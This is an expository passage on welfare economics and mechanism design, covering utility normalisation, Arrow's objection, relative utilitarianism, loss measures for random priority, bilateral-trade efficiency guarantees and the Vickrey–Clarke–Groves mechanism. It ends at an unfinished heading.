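One long-standing objection is that nobody can compare one person's satisfaction with another's. The economist Lionel Robbins pressed this point in the 1930s in his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, which separates claims that observation can test from claims about what ought to happen. According to a summary on Mises Wire, Robbins held that comparisons between people cannot be tested because nobody can look into another person's mind. He still wanted politics to treat people as equals. But the assumption that they have an equal capacity for satisfaction rests, in words that Karni and Weymark (2024) quote in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*,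 on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration".

Kenneth Arrow raised a different objection to the 0-to-1 scale in 1951. The scale depends on each agent's best and worst options, so a new option can change everybody's numbers even if nobody would choose it. Suppose five voters choose between A and B, and three of them prefer A. On this scale, A's total is 3 and B's is 2. Then candidate C enters, and all five voters rank C last.

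| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three voters | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Each of two voters | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total before C enters | 3 | 2 | |
| Total after C enters | 3.2 | 4.7 | 0 |

B is now the best candidate, although every voter still ranks A and B as before. A rule that elects A had a ratio of 1 on this profile before C entered and has a ratio of 0.68 afterwards. Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) note in *Quantifying Inefficiency* that Arrow called adding up such utilities "extremely unsatisfactory" because of this dependence.

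The same table also suggests a reply to Arrow, because C's entry shows that three voters hardly mind whether A or B wins, while the other two mind a great deal. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) makes the point with an example by Pearce. Under option x, four children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth child dies. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth child lives. If these are the only options, unit-range gives x a total of 4 and y a total of 1. The scale reflects how little one toy matters only if it also covers imaginary options in which each of the other children dies. If 1,000 toys are worth 0.999 on that wider scale, y wins by about 5 to 4.

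### Relative utilitarianism

Economists call scaling each person's utilities from 0 to 1 and adding them up relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, showed that it is the only rule that satisfies a set of weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. Arrow had proved that no rule for combining people's preferences into a social ranking can meet a few conditions that look modest. One of these, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that society's choice among the available options not depend on what people think of other options. This makes society ignore how strongly people prefer one option to another, because strength shows only when we compare the two options with others. Dhillon and Mertens chiefly drop this part of the condition.

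The axiomatic case builds on a 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi. If every person and society rank lotteries by expected utility, and society respects unanimous preferences, then social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights, because doubling an agent's utilities and halving the agent's weight leaves the social ranking unchanged. Peitler and Schlag give a fairly short argument that the weights must be equal when every agent's utilities run from 0 to 1. For two agents, the argument is as follows.

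1. Add two imaginary options. E is the best option for agent 1 and the worst for agent 2, and F is the worst for agent 1 and the best for agent 2.
2. Consider E and F alone. If society preferred E, it should still prefer E after the agents swap preferences, because it treats people alike. But the swap gives E the role that F had before, and the labels of the options should not matter either. Society must therefore be indifferent.
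3. Put the real options back. For both agents, each of them lies between the best and the worst option, and adding such options must not change how society ranks the others.
4. On the 0-to-1 scale, E's weighted sum is agent 1's weight and F's is agent 2's weight. Since society is indifferent between E and F, the weights are equal.
5. Remove E and F. By the rule in step 3, the weights stay the same.

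The rule in step 3 replaces Arrow's stricter condition. It lets C change the ranking of A and B in the election above, because C extends the voters' ranges, but a candidate whom every voter places between their best and worst would leave that ranking unchanged. Peitler and Schlag obtain two versions of relative utilitarianism, depending on which of Arrow's conditions they weaken. One scales utilities over the options on the menu, and the other over everything possible in the setting. The children's example favours the wider scale, but using it requires deciding what counts as possible. The ratios for elections and room assignments use utilities scaled over the menu.

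The scale can also reverse a policy recommendation. In one of Peitler and Schlag's examples, a monopolist either charges students $20 and adults $35 or charges everybody $30. With the single price, the adults' gain from buying rises from $61,250 to $80,000, while the students' gain falls from $10,000 to $2,500, so the total in dollars goes up. As a share of what each group would gain if the product were free, the adults' gain rises from 25 to 33 per cent and the students' gain falls from 25 to 6 per cent. If the groups are equally large, relative utilitarianism therefore ranks the separate prices above the single price.

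Karni and Weymark replace the conditions about adding and removing options with one about fairness. They measure how strongly someone prefers p to q by the equivalent change in the probability of getting their favourite option rather than their least favourite. If a student is indifferent between one room and a 60 per cent chance of her favourite room (with her least favourite otherwise), and between another room and a 40 per cent chance, she prefers the first room to the second with strength 0.2. If two people have opposite preferences of equal strength between p and q, and everyone else is indifferent, Karni and Weymark require society to be indifferent too. Together with Harsanyi's conditions, this implies relative utilitarianism.

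They concede that this treats people as having equal capacities for well-being even if their capacities differ. They also answer Amartya Sen and Weymark's objection that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't establish utilitarianism, because von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities represent choices between lotteries and need not measure well-being. Their answer is that using these utilities to measure well-being is a normative judgement. That seems the right way to defend the 0-to-1 scale, and it means accepting Robbins's point.

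Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, find other problems with the scale. Suppose one person is indifferent between a middling income and an even chance of the highest or the lowest, while a more cautious person needs a 75 per cent chance of the highest to be indifferent. The scale values the middling income at 0.5 for the first person and 0.75 for the second, so it counts the second as happier with the same income merely because they are more cautious. Income also has no natural maximum to set at 1. Fleurbaey and Zuber propose giving everyone's utility function the same level and slope at a poverty line instead. This makes sense for income, but candidates and rooms have no obvious poverty line.

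### A guarantee that compares nobody

A ratio proved for normalised utilities implies a weaker guarantee that doesn't require comparing different people's utilities. For a number a between 0 and 1, Aziz calls an outcome a-Pareto-optimal if no other achievable outcome gives everybody at least 1/a times their present utility and somebody more. With a = 1/2, no alternative can more than double everybody's utility. With a = 1, this is ordinary Pareto efficiency.

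Suppose an outcome with normalised utilities $u_i$ achieves at least a fraction a of the highest possible total W, so that $\sum_i u_i \ge aW$. If it were not a-Pareto-optimal, another outcome would have utilities $u'_i$ with $a\,u'_i \ge u_i$ for every agent and a strict inequality for at least one. Adding these up gives

$$a\sum_i u'_i \;>\; \sum_i u_i \;\ge\; aW,$$

and dividing by a gives a total above W, which is impossible. Now multiply agent i's utilities by any positive number. Both sides of $a\,u'_i \ge u_i$ change by the same factor, so an alternative that fails the test on the normalised scale fails it on every other scale too. The guarantee therefore holds for the agents' real utilities, whatever their multipliers.

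The guarantee doesn't hold under every change of the zero point. Suppose two agents each value a different item at 1 and the other at 0. A random assignment gives each of them 0.5 and the best assignment gives each 1, so a is 1/2. If we subtract 0.4 from all the values, each agent gets 0.1 from the random assignment and 0.6 from the best one, so a falls to 1/6, although the preferences are the same. Adding a positive constant never lowers a, because it raises the outcome's utilities by a larger proportion than those of any better alternative. The guarantee therefore still holds when agents' worst items have positive value, but it can fail when some items have negative value.

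For random priority with 10,000 agents, the proven ratio of 0.0061 implies only that no other lottery over assignments makes every agent more than about 165 times as well off. The largest possible improvement for everyone can be much smaller than the ratio suggests. In the profile of a hundred identical rankings, the ratio is only 0.145, but 91 agents want only item 1, and together they already get it with probability 0.91, so no alternative can raise all 91 agents' utilities by more than 10 per cent.

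The guarantee is weak because it doesn't depend on how an outcome distributes its benefits. A fixed queue always produces a Pareto-efficient assignment when preferences are strict, so a is 1, yet its worst-case ratio under unit-range is of order 1/n. The value of a also doesn't reflect what random priority gains over the queue by shuffling the order.

### Six axioms for a loss

Dividing by the optimum works well for a quantity with a natural zero, such as total driving time in a road network. If drivers take 4/3 of the shortest possible total time, the fraction has the same meaning in every city. Utilities that represent preferences over lotteries have no natural zero, and adding a constant to them changes the fraction. Subtracting from the optimum instead cancels the constant. Gonczarowski and Segev therefore measure how far an outcome falls short of the best one, and derive this measure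 from axioms.

They look for a rule that assigns every outcome in every situation an inefficiency of at least 0 and that satisfies six requirements.

1. An outcome that is worse for somebody and better for nobody has a higher inefficiency.
2. The agents' names do not matter.
3. The inefficiency of a lottery is the average inefficiency of its outcomes.
4. Removing options does not change the difference in inefficiency between two remaining outcomes, provided that each agent's best option and worst Pareto-efficient outcome stay equally good.
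5. Placing several copies of the same group side by side does not change the difference between two outcomes.
6. In every situation, some outcome has an inefficiency of zero.

Only one measure meets all six, apart from the choice of unit:

$$\mathrm{loss}(x) = \max_{y} V(y) - V(x), \qquad V(x) = \frac1n\left(\frac{u_1(x)-b_1}{t_1-b_1} + \dots + \frac{u_n(x)-b_n}{t_n-b_n}\right).$$

Here $t_i$ and $b_i$ are agent i's highest and lowest utility among the Pareto-efficient outcomes, including lotteries. The loss is the shortfall from the best total, averaged over agents, with each agent's utility measured in units of its range over efficient outcomes. Adding a constant to an agent's utilities or multiplying them by a positive constant doesn't change the loss.

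Requirement 3 makes the measure linear in the utilities, and requirement 1 makes every agent's weight positive. Requirement 4 keeps the weights the same in all situations with the same number of agents, requirement 2 makes them equal across agents, and requirement 5 turns the sum into an average. Requirement 6 sets the loss of the best outcome to zero. Without it, one could add 1 to every loss and still satisfy the other five.

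Requirement 4 also excludes the ratio, even after normalisation. Suppose two agents value option P at (1, 0), Q at (0, 1), R at (0.9, 0.9) and S at (0.6, 0). The best total is 1.8, so P achieves 56 per cent of it and S achieves 33 per cent, a gap of 22 percentage points. Without R, each agent's best option and worst efficient outcome have the same values, but the best total falls to 1. P then achieves 100 per cent and S 60 per cent, so the gap grows to 40 points. The losses of P and S differ by 0.2 in both cases.

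Using the loss also avoids Arrow's objection when the added options are inefficient. In the election with five voters, the efficient outcomes are A, B and lotteries between them, whether or not C is available, so the loss is 0 for A and 0.2 for B in both cases. The objection still applies when the added options are efficient. In the example with the children, x is best if the menu contains only x and y, but y is best once the menu includes the options in which one of the other children dies.

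Because the unit is arbitrary, Gonczarowski and Segev interpret only comparisons between losses. Outcome A has half the loss of outcome B if society is indifferent between A and a coin flip between B and the optimum. One can compare losses in two situations in a similar way by embedding both situations in a larger one.

The measure still compares people, because it gives everyone's range the same weight, but this equal weighting comes from the axioms and not from an assumption about feelings. Gonczarowski and Segev say that others may debate their axioms. If requirement 4 refers to each agent's worst option overall instead of the worst efficient outcome, the same method yields the average loss on the ordinary unit-range scale.

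### Random priority's worst loss

Gonczarowski and Segev apply the measure to assigning n items to n agents, with strict preferences and no money. They prove that random priority's loss is at most ln 2, or about 0.693, and that every ordinal mechanism has a loss of at least 1/2 − 1/n on some profile. No ordinal mechanism can therefore reduce random priority's worst-case loss over all n by more than about 28 per cent.

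For the upper bound, they adapt the proof that Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues gave for the ratio. Random priority always picks a Pareto-efficient assignment. For mechanisms that do so, the worst loss on the new scale is no higher than the worst loss under unit-range. Pushing blocks of values towards 0 or 1 works again, and it is easier than before because the loss changes linearly as a block moves. The turn-by-turn count of good and bad agents then limits the loss. If the optimal welfare is a share s of the number of agents, the loss per agent is at most

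$$(2-s)\,\ln\frac{2}{2-s}.$$

This is 0.10 for s = 0.1 and 0.43 for s = 0.5, and it reaches ln 2 at s = 1.

Gonczarowski and Segev did not try to find the best constant. Adamczyk and colleagues proved a guarantee that gives a better one: random priority achieves at least W²/(en) when the optimum is W. With s = W/n, this limits the loss per agent to s − s²/e, which is at most 1 − 1/e, or 0.632. The possible improvement over random priority then falls from 28 per cent to 21 per cent.

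These percentages are less impressive than they look. In any efficient assignment, every agent's scaled utility is between 0 and 1, so the loss is at most 1. Even a fixed queue is therefore within a factor of two of the best ordinal mechanism when n is large. Its loss can approach 1. In the earlier example, where each agent takes the only item that the next one wants, a hundred agents achieve a welfare of 1 when 99 is possible, so the loss is 0.98. Shuffling the queue lowers the worst loss from nearly 1 to at most 0.632, whereas it improves the worst ratio from order 1/n to order 1/√n.

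Mechanisms that can pick inefficient outcomes have no upper limit on their worst-case loss. Suppose agents 1 and 2 value item X at 1, item Y at 0.99 and the other two items at almost 0, while agents 3 and 4 value those other two items at 1 and 0.99 and X and Y at almost 0. Every efficient assignment gives each agent an item worth 1 or 0.99 to them, so the unit for each agent is only 0.01. A uniformly random assignment gives each agent an almost worthless item half the time, so its loss is nearly 50, although its ratio on the same profile is 0.5. Moving the 0.99 closer to 1 raises the loss without limit.

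In elections, this would disqualify the harmonic rule and the other rules that sometimes elect a random candidate, because that candidate may be worse than another for every voter. Random favourite would still qualify, since a drawn voter's favourite is always efficient when voters have strict preferences. The rules with good worst-case ratios include a random candidate to protect that ratio, so different mechanisms do well under the two measures. The unlimited losses look like a defect of the measure, because they arise when the agents are nearly indifferent among the efficient outcomes.

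Computing the loss on actual preferences requires each agent's worst item among all efficient assignments. There is probably no fast algorithm for deciding whether an agent could get a particular item in such an assignment, but Gonczarowski and Segev found a fast way to identify the worst one. Their method moves up the agent's ranking from the bottom and stops at the first item for which all the other agents could simultaneously get items they prefer to it. A standard matching algorithm can check each item.

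### The two measures have different worst profiles

In the profile of a hundred identical rankings, where ten agents have graded values, random priority achieves a welfare of 1.45 out of a possible 10, a ratio of 0.145. Because everyone ranks the items alike, every assignment is efficient, so the unit-range values are already on the scale needed to compute the loss. The shortfall of 8.55, spread over a hundred agents, is a loss of only 0.086 per agent.

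Gonczarowski and Segev prove their lower bound with a profile of n agents in which agent i values the first i items at nearly 1 and the rest at nearly 0. By the symmetrisation lemma, we can assume that an ordinal mechanism gives every agent each item with probability 1/n. With a hundred agents, each agent i from 1 to 99 then expects about i/100. Agent 100 would value every item at nearly 1, but scaling stretches the tiny differences between its values to the full range from 0 to 1, so it expects 0.5. The total is about 50. Giving each agent i item i yields about 99, because the first 99 agents get nearly 1 each and agent 100 gets its worst item.

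| Agents with graded values, out of 100 | Optimum | Random priority | Ratio | Loss per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.45 | 0.145 | 0.086 |
| 50 | 50 | 13.25 | 0.265 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 99 | 50 | 0.505 | 0.49 |

As the number of agents with graded values grows from 10 to 100, the ratio improves and the loss gets worse. The ratio is lowest when even the best assignment can satisfy only about √n agents, because missing most of them then removes most of the achievable welfare. The loss is highest when the best assignment could satisfy nearly everyone. About nine people miss out in the first row and about 49 in the last. A housing office that cares about the number of disappointed people would therefore consider the last row worse, although that row's ratio is more than three times as high.

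The profile with specialists and a crowd limits all truthful mechanisms to a ratio of about 0.04, but it causes little loss, because a shortfall of about 97 over 10,000 agents is only about 0.01 per person. The bound of 1/2 − 1/n covers only ordinal mechanisms, and this profile cannot extend it to truthful mechanisms that use numerical utilities. It remains open whether such a mechanism could have a much lower worst-case loss than random priority.

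## Trade between one buyer and one seller: where zero lies

Measuring a loss instead of a ratio avoids the choice of a zero point. Bilateral trade, in which one seller owns an item that one buyer may want, shows how much that choice affects a ratio. Suppose the seller would sell a painting for 99 dollars or more and the buyer would pay up to 100 dollars. If we assume a dollar is worth the same to each trader, we can add their values without unit-range or unit-sum normalisation.

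The seller values the item at s and the buyer values it at b. Welfare is the value of the item to whoever ends up with it, so it is b after a trade and s otherwise. Gains from trade are b − s if the item changes hands and 0 if it doesn't. The price cancels out of both, because the seller receives what the buyer pays.

If the seller keeps the painting, welfare is 99 per cent of the optimum, but the gains from trade are zero. The shortfall is one dollar on both measures, and the traders' preferences are the same. The seller's zero is having given up the item when we measure welfare, and still owning it when we measure gains from trade. Moving the zero is an affine shift like those in the first section.

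### A share of the gains implies the same share of welfare

Let M be the seller's average value and G the highest possible average gains, so that the best possible welfare is M + G. Suppose a mechanism secures gains g of at least βG, for some β between 0 and 1. Its welfare is then

$$M + g \;\ge\; M + \beta G \;\ge\; \beta\,(M+G),$$

where the last step uses M ≥ 0. A guarantee for gains is therefore also a guarantee for welfare. In the other direction, welfare of at least β(M + G) implies only that

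$$g \;\ge\; \beta G - (1-\beta) M.$$

The right-hand side can be zero or negative. For the painting, M = 99 and G = 1, so the right-hand side is 0 when β = 0.99.

The first implication fails if the seller's value can be negative. Suppose an old boiler costs its owner 50 dollars to scrap and is worth 100 to a buyer. The possible gains from trade are 150 and the best welfare is 100. Trading half the time achieves half of the gains, but average welfare is 25, a quarter of the optimum.

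### Posted prices and the impossibility theorem

A posted-price mechanism offers both traders a price p, and they trade if both accept, which honest traders do when s ≤ p ≤ b. It is truthful because no report changes the price, so a lie can only cause a trade at a loss or prevent a profitable one. The mechanism is also budget-balanced, since the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, and nobody loses by taking part.

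A truthful mechanism can also trade whenever b exceeds s, if it charges the buyer s and pays the seller b. Each trader's price then depends only on the other's report. But somebody else must contribute b − s, the entire gain from the trade, every time.

Without a subsidy, a deterministic mechanism that is truthful, voluntary and budget-balanced must use a posted price. *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (Dobzinski and Shaulker, 2026) gives a short argument for this. For a given buyer's report, the price the seller receives cannot depend on the seller's report, or the seller would send whichever report brought the highest price. Similarly, the price the buyer pays cannot depend on the buyer's report. The two prices are the same, so the price depends on neither report.

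Bayesian truthfulness is a weaker requirement, under which honesty need only be a trader's best strategy on average, given the distribution of the other trader's value and assuming that the other is honest. Suppose the values are independent and have positive densities on overlapping ranges. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that even a Bayesian truthful mechanism then cannot be fully efficient, trading exactly when b exceeds s, unless it runs a deficit or makes some traders worse off by taking part.

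Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, restate the budget condition behind this theorem. If x(s, b) is the probability of trade, the largest average surplus that a mechanism can have after giving both traders enough to be honest is

$$\Lambda(x)=\mathbb E\Big[x(s,b)\,\big(b-s-h_B(b)-h_S(s)\big)\Big],\qquad h_B(b)=\frac{1-F_B(b)}{f_B(b)},\quad h_S(s)=\frac{F_S(s)}{f_S(s)},$$

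where F is the probability of a value at or below a given level and f is the density. The two fractions are the cost of honesty: a buyer with a high value must get a discount, or it would pretend to have a lower one, and the seller must get a corresponding premium.

If both values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, $b-s-h_B(b)-h_S(s)$ equals 2(b − s) − 1. Trading whenever b exceeds s gives average gains of 1/6 and a trade half the time, so Λ is 2/6 − 1/2 = −1/6, a deficit as large as the gains. The best Bayesian truthful mechanism trades only if b exceeds s by at least 1/4, which makes Λ zero.

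| Uniform values | Average gains | Share of best gains | Share of best welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0 | 0% | 75% |
| Posted price of 1/2 | 0.125 | 75% | 94% |
| Best Bayesian truthful mechanism | 0.141 | 84% | 96% |
| Trade whenever b > s, with a subsidy | 0.167 | 100% | 100% |

### A worst case over distributions

A posted price has a ratio of zero in the worst case over individual values. For example, at a price of 50, a seller with value 1 and a buyer with value 49 don't trade, so welfare is 1/49 of the optimum.

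Choosing the price at random does not help. Suppose there are k possible pairs of traders, in which the seller's value is 1, 1,000, 1,000,000 and so on, and the buyer's is always 999 times the seller's. No price suits two of these pairs, so for at least one of them the random price is suitable with probability at most 1/k. On that pair the mechanism achieves at most 1/k of the gains from trade and at most 1/k + 1/999 of the welfare. Both shares approach zero with more pairs and wider gaps between the buyer's and seller's values.

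Researchers therefore assume that the designer knows the distributions of the two values, $F_S$ and $F_B$, and can choose the price accordingly. The worst case is over pairs of distributions:

$$\inf_{F_S,F_B}\;\max_p\;\frac{\mathbb E[\text{welfare at price } p]}{\mathbb E[\max(s,b)]}.$$

This is a ratio of expectations. The ratio for gains has the same form, with gains in the numerator and G in the denominator. The designer now moves after the adversary, whereas in the earlier sections the adversary chose the worst profile after the mechanism was fixed. Nearly all the bounds also require the two values to be independent.

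### What a posted price keeps of welfare

Blumrosen and Dobzinski (2016) show in *(Almost) Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that a price equal to the median of the seller's distribution always secures at least half of the optimal welfare.

- If b is below m, there is no trade. Trading could have added at most b, and only when s is below b, which happens at most half the time, so the loss is at most m/2. The seller's average value is at least m/2, because it is m or more half the time.
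- If b is at least m, the seller sells half the time, which contributes b/2 to welfare. Sellers who value the item more than b keep it, as they should. The optimum gets at most b from all other sellers, so the mechanism achieves at least half.

The buyer's median value does not work as a price. The buyer's value could be close to zero with probability slightly above one half, and a million otherwise. The median is then close to zero, and a seller who values the item at 1 refuses that price.

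Drawing the price at random raises the guarantee to 1 − 1/e, or 0.632. Blumrosen and Dobzinski draw a number x between 1/e and 1 with density 1/x, and post the price that the seller would accept with probability x. Suppose the seller's value is below b with probability y, where y is at least 1/e. Trades then contribute

$$\int_{1/e}^{y} x\cdot b\cdot\frac1x\,dx = \Big(y-\frac1e\Big)b.$$

Sellers with values of b or more contribute at least (1 − y)b, so the total is at least (1 − 1/e)b. If those sellers' values exceed b, the mechanism and the optimum gain the same amount, which can only raise the ratio. The designer needs to know only the seller's distribution to run the lottery. If the designer also knows the buyer's distribution, some single price does at least as well as the lottery does on average.

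Kang, Pernice and Vondrák (2021), in *Fixed-Price Approximations in Bilateral Trade*, raised the bound for a single price by 0.0001, which showed that a ratio above 1 − 1/e was possible. *On the Optimal Fixed-Price Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (Cai and Wu, 2023) proved that the best ratio is between 0.72 and 0.7381, and *Improved Approximation Ratios of Fixed-Price Mechanisms in Bilateral Trades* (Liu, Ren and Wang, 2023) proved that it is between 0.71 and 0.7381. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade*, found the exact value, 0.738024. Jiang, Gao and Cai found the same value independently.

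A simple pair of distributions comes close to this worst case. The seller's value is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The buyer's value is 100 with probability 1 per cent and 0.99 otherwise. The optimal average welfare is about 2. At a price of 0.9, both kinds of buyer would buy, but a seller who values the item at 1 would not sell. At a price of 1, both kinds of seller would sell, but a buyer who values the item at 0.99 would not buy. Average welfare is about 1.5 at either price, or 75 per cent of the optimum. According to Lin and colleagues, the worst cases have the same structure, with the seller's values spread over a range.

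The designer needs little information about the traders' values. Cai and Wu show that a lottery over prices achieves the same worst-case ratio when the designer knows only one of the two distributions as when the designer knows both. The limit of 1 − 1/e that Kang and colleagues gave for a designer who knows only the seller's distribution applies only to prices drawn from that distribution's quantiles, as Blumrosen and Dobzinski's are. Knowing only one trader's average value is enough to guarantee 2/3. Posting a single past value from the seller's distribution as the price guarantees 1/2, or 3/4 if both traders' values have the same distribution. Liu, Ren and Wang show that no other use of that value does better.

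### Why a posted price can lose nearly all the gains

For gains from trade, the best posted price guarantees no positive fraction. To see why, note that a trade with a gain of b − s could happen at any price between s and b. The best average gains are therefore the probability that a price x lies between the two values, added up over all x:

$$G=\int_0^\infty \Pr(s\le x)\,\Pr(b\ge x)\,dx.$$

Suppose the buyer's value is at least x with probability e^(−x), and the seller's value is at most x with probability e^(x−19) for x up to 19. The product is then e^(−19) for every x from 0 to 19, and adding the part above 19 gives G = 20e^(−19). A posted price p secures

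$$\Pr(s\le p)\,\mathbb E[(b-p)_+]+\Pr(b\ge p)\,\mathbb E[(p-s)_+],$$

where the subscript + means that negative amounts count as 0. Each term is at most e^(−19), so no price secures more than a tenth of the gains. With a range of length N instead of 19, the share is at most 2/(N + 1). Worthwhile trades are spread evenly over the whole range of prices, and any single price catches only those around it. But the seller's average value is about 18, so every price, and even a ban on trade, achieves more than 99.9999 per cent of the best welfare.

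If each trader accepts p with probability at least q, the two terms in the formula add up to at least qG, because (b − s)₊ never exceeds (b − p)₊ + (p − s)₊. A 2008 result by Preston McAfee covers the special case where the seller's median is below the buyer's. Any price between the medians then has q ≥ 1/2 and secures at least half of the gains. *Fixed Price Approximability of the Optimal Gain From Trade* (2017) extends this to all pairs of distributions by choosing a price that each trader accepts with the same probability q. Whenever b is at least s, at least one trader accepts, so the probability r of a worthwhile trade is at most 2q. The price therefore secures at least r/2 of the gains, though r is tiny in the example above.

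Lotteries over posted prices don't help. The one other way to remain truthful is to charge the buyer more than the seller receives and destroy the difference. This doesn't help deterministic mechanisms. Suppose one trades when the seller values the item at 0 and the buyer at 10, and also when they value it at 11 and 21. If the seller's value is 0 and the buyer's is 21, the buyer could claim a value of 10, so the buyer pays at most 10. The seller could claim a value of 11, so the seller must receive at least 11, and the mechanism runs a deficit. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker, 2026) shows that a mechanism that is truthful only in expectation can avoid such deficits by trading with probability below 1. On some distributions it leaves both traders arbitrarily better off than any budget-balanced truthful mechanism does. It still cannot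 guarantee a constant fraction of the best gains, even if the destroyed money counts as a gain.

### Letting one trader make an offer

To guarantee a fraction of the gains from trade, we have to weaken the requirement to Bayesian truthfulness. In the random-offerer mechanism, a coin flip decides which trader makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and that trader picks the most profitable price given the distribution of the other's value.

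The coin flip matters because either trader may ask for too much. Suppose the seller values the item at 0 and the buyer's value is at least x with probability 1/x, for x from 1 to 1,000. Any price in this range earns the seller 1 on average, so a tiny extra chance that the buyer values the item at 1,000 makes 1,000 the best price. The seller then sells about once in a thousand times, and the average gain from trade is about 1 out of a possible 7.9. If the buyer makes the offer, it offers 0 and the seller accepts, so the average gain is the full 7.9. The coin flip averages about 4.5, or 56 per cent of the possible gains. As the range of values widens, this share falls towards 50 per cent.

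Deng, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade*, proved the first constant guarantee. For a seller with value c, let m be the median value among buyers who value the item more than c. The upper half of these buyers accounts for at least half of the possible gains. Their gains up to m are no more than the seller could earn by asking for m. The proof bounds the rest by what the buyers could earn with their own offers. The best possible gains are therefore at most twice those from the seller's offers plus eight times those from the buyer's offers, which gives a guarantee of 1/10. A refinement raised it to 1/8.23.

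Later work improved this to 0.317, and *Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (Jo, 2026) then improved it to 1/π, or about 0.318. The current guarantee is 1/e, or about 0.368, from *The Power of Simple Mechanisms* (Bei, Wu and Zhou, 2026). Conversely, *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (Shang and Chen, 2026) constructs distributions on which the mechanism achieves only 0.437 of the gains.

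Liu, Qin and colleagues found that the best Bayesian truthful mechanism that is voluntary and runs no average deficit always secures at least half of the gains from trade, and that no larger share can be guaranteed in general. The same mechanism also maximises welfare, because M doesn't depend on the mechanism. Liu, Qin and Wang (2026) prove in *Sharp Second-Best Welfare in Bilateral and Matching Markets* that its worst welfare ratio is 0.888. The two ratios are worst for different distributions.

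A mechanism by Dobzinski and Shaulker falls between these mechanisms and posted prices. The buyer makes the offer but may not go below a reserve price. The seller only accepts or refuses, so honesty is always best for the seller. With a suitable reserve, the mechanism guarantees 0.746 of the optimal welfare, slightly more than any posted price can.

| Mechanism | Who must know the distributions | Truthful | Welfare guaranteed | Gains guaranteed |
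|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price at the seller's median | designer (the seller's median only) | yes | 0.5 | 0 |
| Best posted price | designer | yes | 0.738 | 0 |
| Buyer's offer above a reserve | designer and buyer | seller yes, buyer Bayesian | at least 0.746 | not analysed |
| Random offerer | each trader (the other's only) | Bayesian | 0.368 to 0.5 | 0.368 to 0.437 |
| Best Bayesian mechanism | designer and both traders | Bayesian | 0.888 | 0.5 |

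The numbers in the last two rows depend on what the traders know. Dobzinski and Shaulker warn that a Bayesian mechanism may perform much worse if even one trader is slightly wrong about a distribution. A trader who faces a posted price needs to know only what the item is worth to them.

### Which ratio answers which question

The best posted price has a worst-case ratio of 0.738 for welfare, compared with at most 0.5 for the random offerer. For gains from trade, the random offerer's ratio is 0.368 and the posted price's is 0. The choice of zero therefore determines which mechanism looks better, even though everyone's preferences are the same.

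Welfare is the natural measure for a government that wants to know how much of the value of land or radio licences is lost because they stay with the wrong owners. Gains from trade are the better measure for someone designing or paying for a marketplace. Without the marketplace the sellers would keep their items, so the 99 dollars that the painting was already worth to its owner should not count towards what the marketplace achieves.

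The guarantee of zero understates how well posted prices can perform, though, because it comes from distributions whose possible gains are tiny compared with the seller's value. Lin and colleagues calculated the share of the gains that the best price guarantees for each ratio of G to M. Adding the guaranteed gains to M and dividing by M + G gives the corresponding share of welfare.

| Possible gains, relative to the seller's average value | Gains guaranteed by the best price | Welfare guaranteed by the best price | Welfare without trade |
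|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 times | 64% | 74% | 28% |
| equal | 54% | 77% | 50% |
| a tenth | 36% | 94% | 91% |
| a hundredth | 26% | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The worst case for welfare is in the first row, where a posted price achieves far more than no trade. Further down, the welfare ratio approaches 1 with or without a market, while the guaranteed share of the gains falls slowly. A designer who can estimate the possible gains relative to the sellers' values can use the matching row instead of either worst case. For second-hand cars with possible gains of about a tenth of what the cars are worth to their owners, a well-chosen price guarantees at least 36 per cent of those gains.

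## Auctions and procurement with payments

An auction with payments needs no normalisation because bidders' values are all measured in money, as in bilateral trade. A bidder's value for a bundle of items is the highest price the bidder would pay for it, and getting nothing is worth 0. Treating a dollar as worth the same to everyone favours bidders who can pay more.

A bidder with valuation $v_i$ who receives bundle S and pays p has utility $v_i(S) - p$. Social welfare is the sum of the bidders' values for what they receive, because payments again cancel out.

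### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism with two items

Suppose bidders A and B compete for items X and Y.

| | X | Y | X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's value | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| B's value | 5 | 2 | 6 |

In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism (VCG), bidders report all these values. The mechanism chooses the allocation with the highest total and charges each bidder the loss it causes the others. Here A gets Y and B gets X, each worth 5 to its winner, for a total of 10. Without A, B would get both items, worth 6 to B, so A pays 6 − 5 = 1. Without B, A would get both items, worth 8 to A, so B pays 8 − 5 = 3.

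A's report can change which items A gets, but B's report alone determines what each bundle costs A.

| A gets | A's value | B gets | A pays | A's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 5 | X, worth 5 | 1 | 4 |
| X | 6 | Y, worth 2 | 4 | 2 |
| both | 8 | nothing | 6 | 2 |
| nothing | 0 | both, worth 6 | 0 | 0 |

Honesty gets A the first row, which is the best one. In general, if $h_i$ is the highest total the others could reach without bidder i, then i's utility is

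$$v_i(S_i) + \sum_{k \neq i} v_k(S_k) - h_i .$$

Bidder i cannot influence $h_i$. The rest of i's utility is total welfare, which the mechanism maximises if i reports honestly, so i cannot gain by lying. VCG is therefore truthful and has a ratio of 1 for any number of bidders and items, so requiring truthfulness alone causes no welfare loss here.

### Too many bundles

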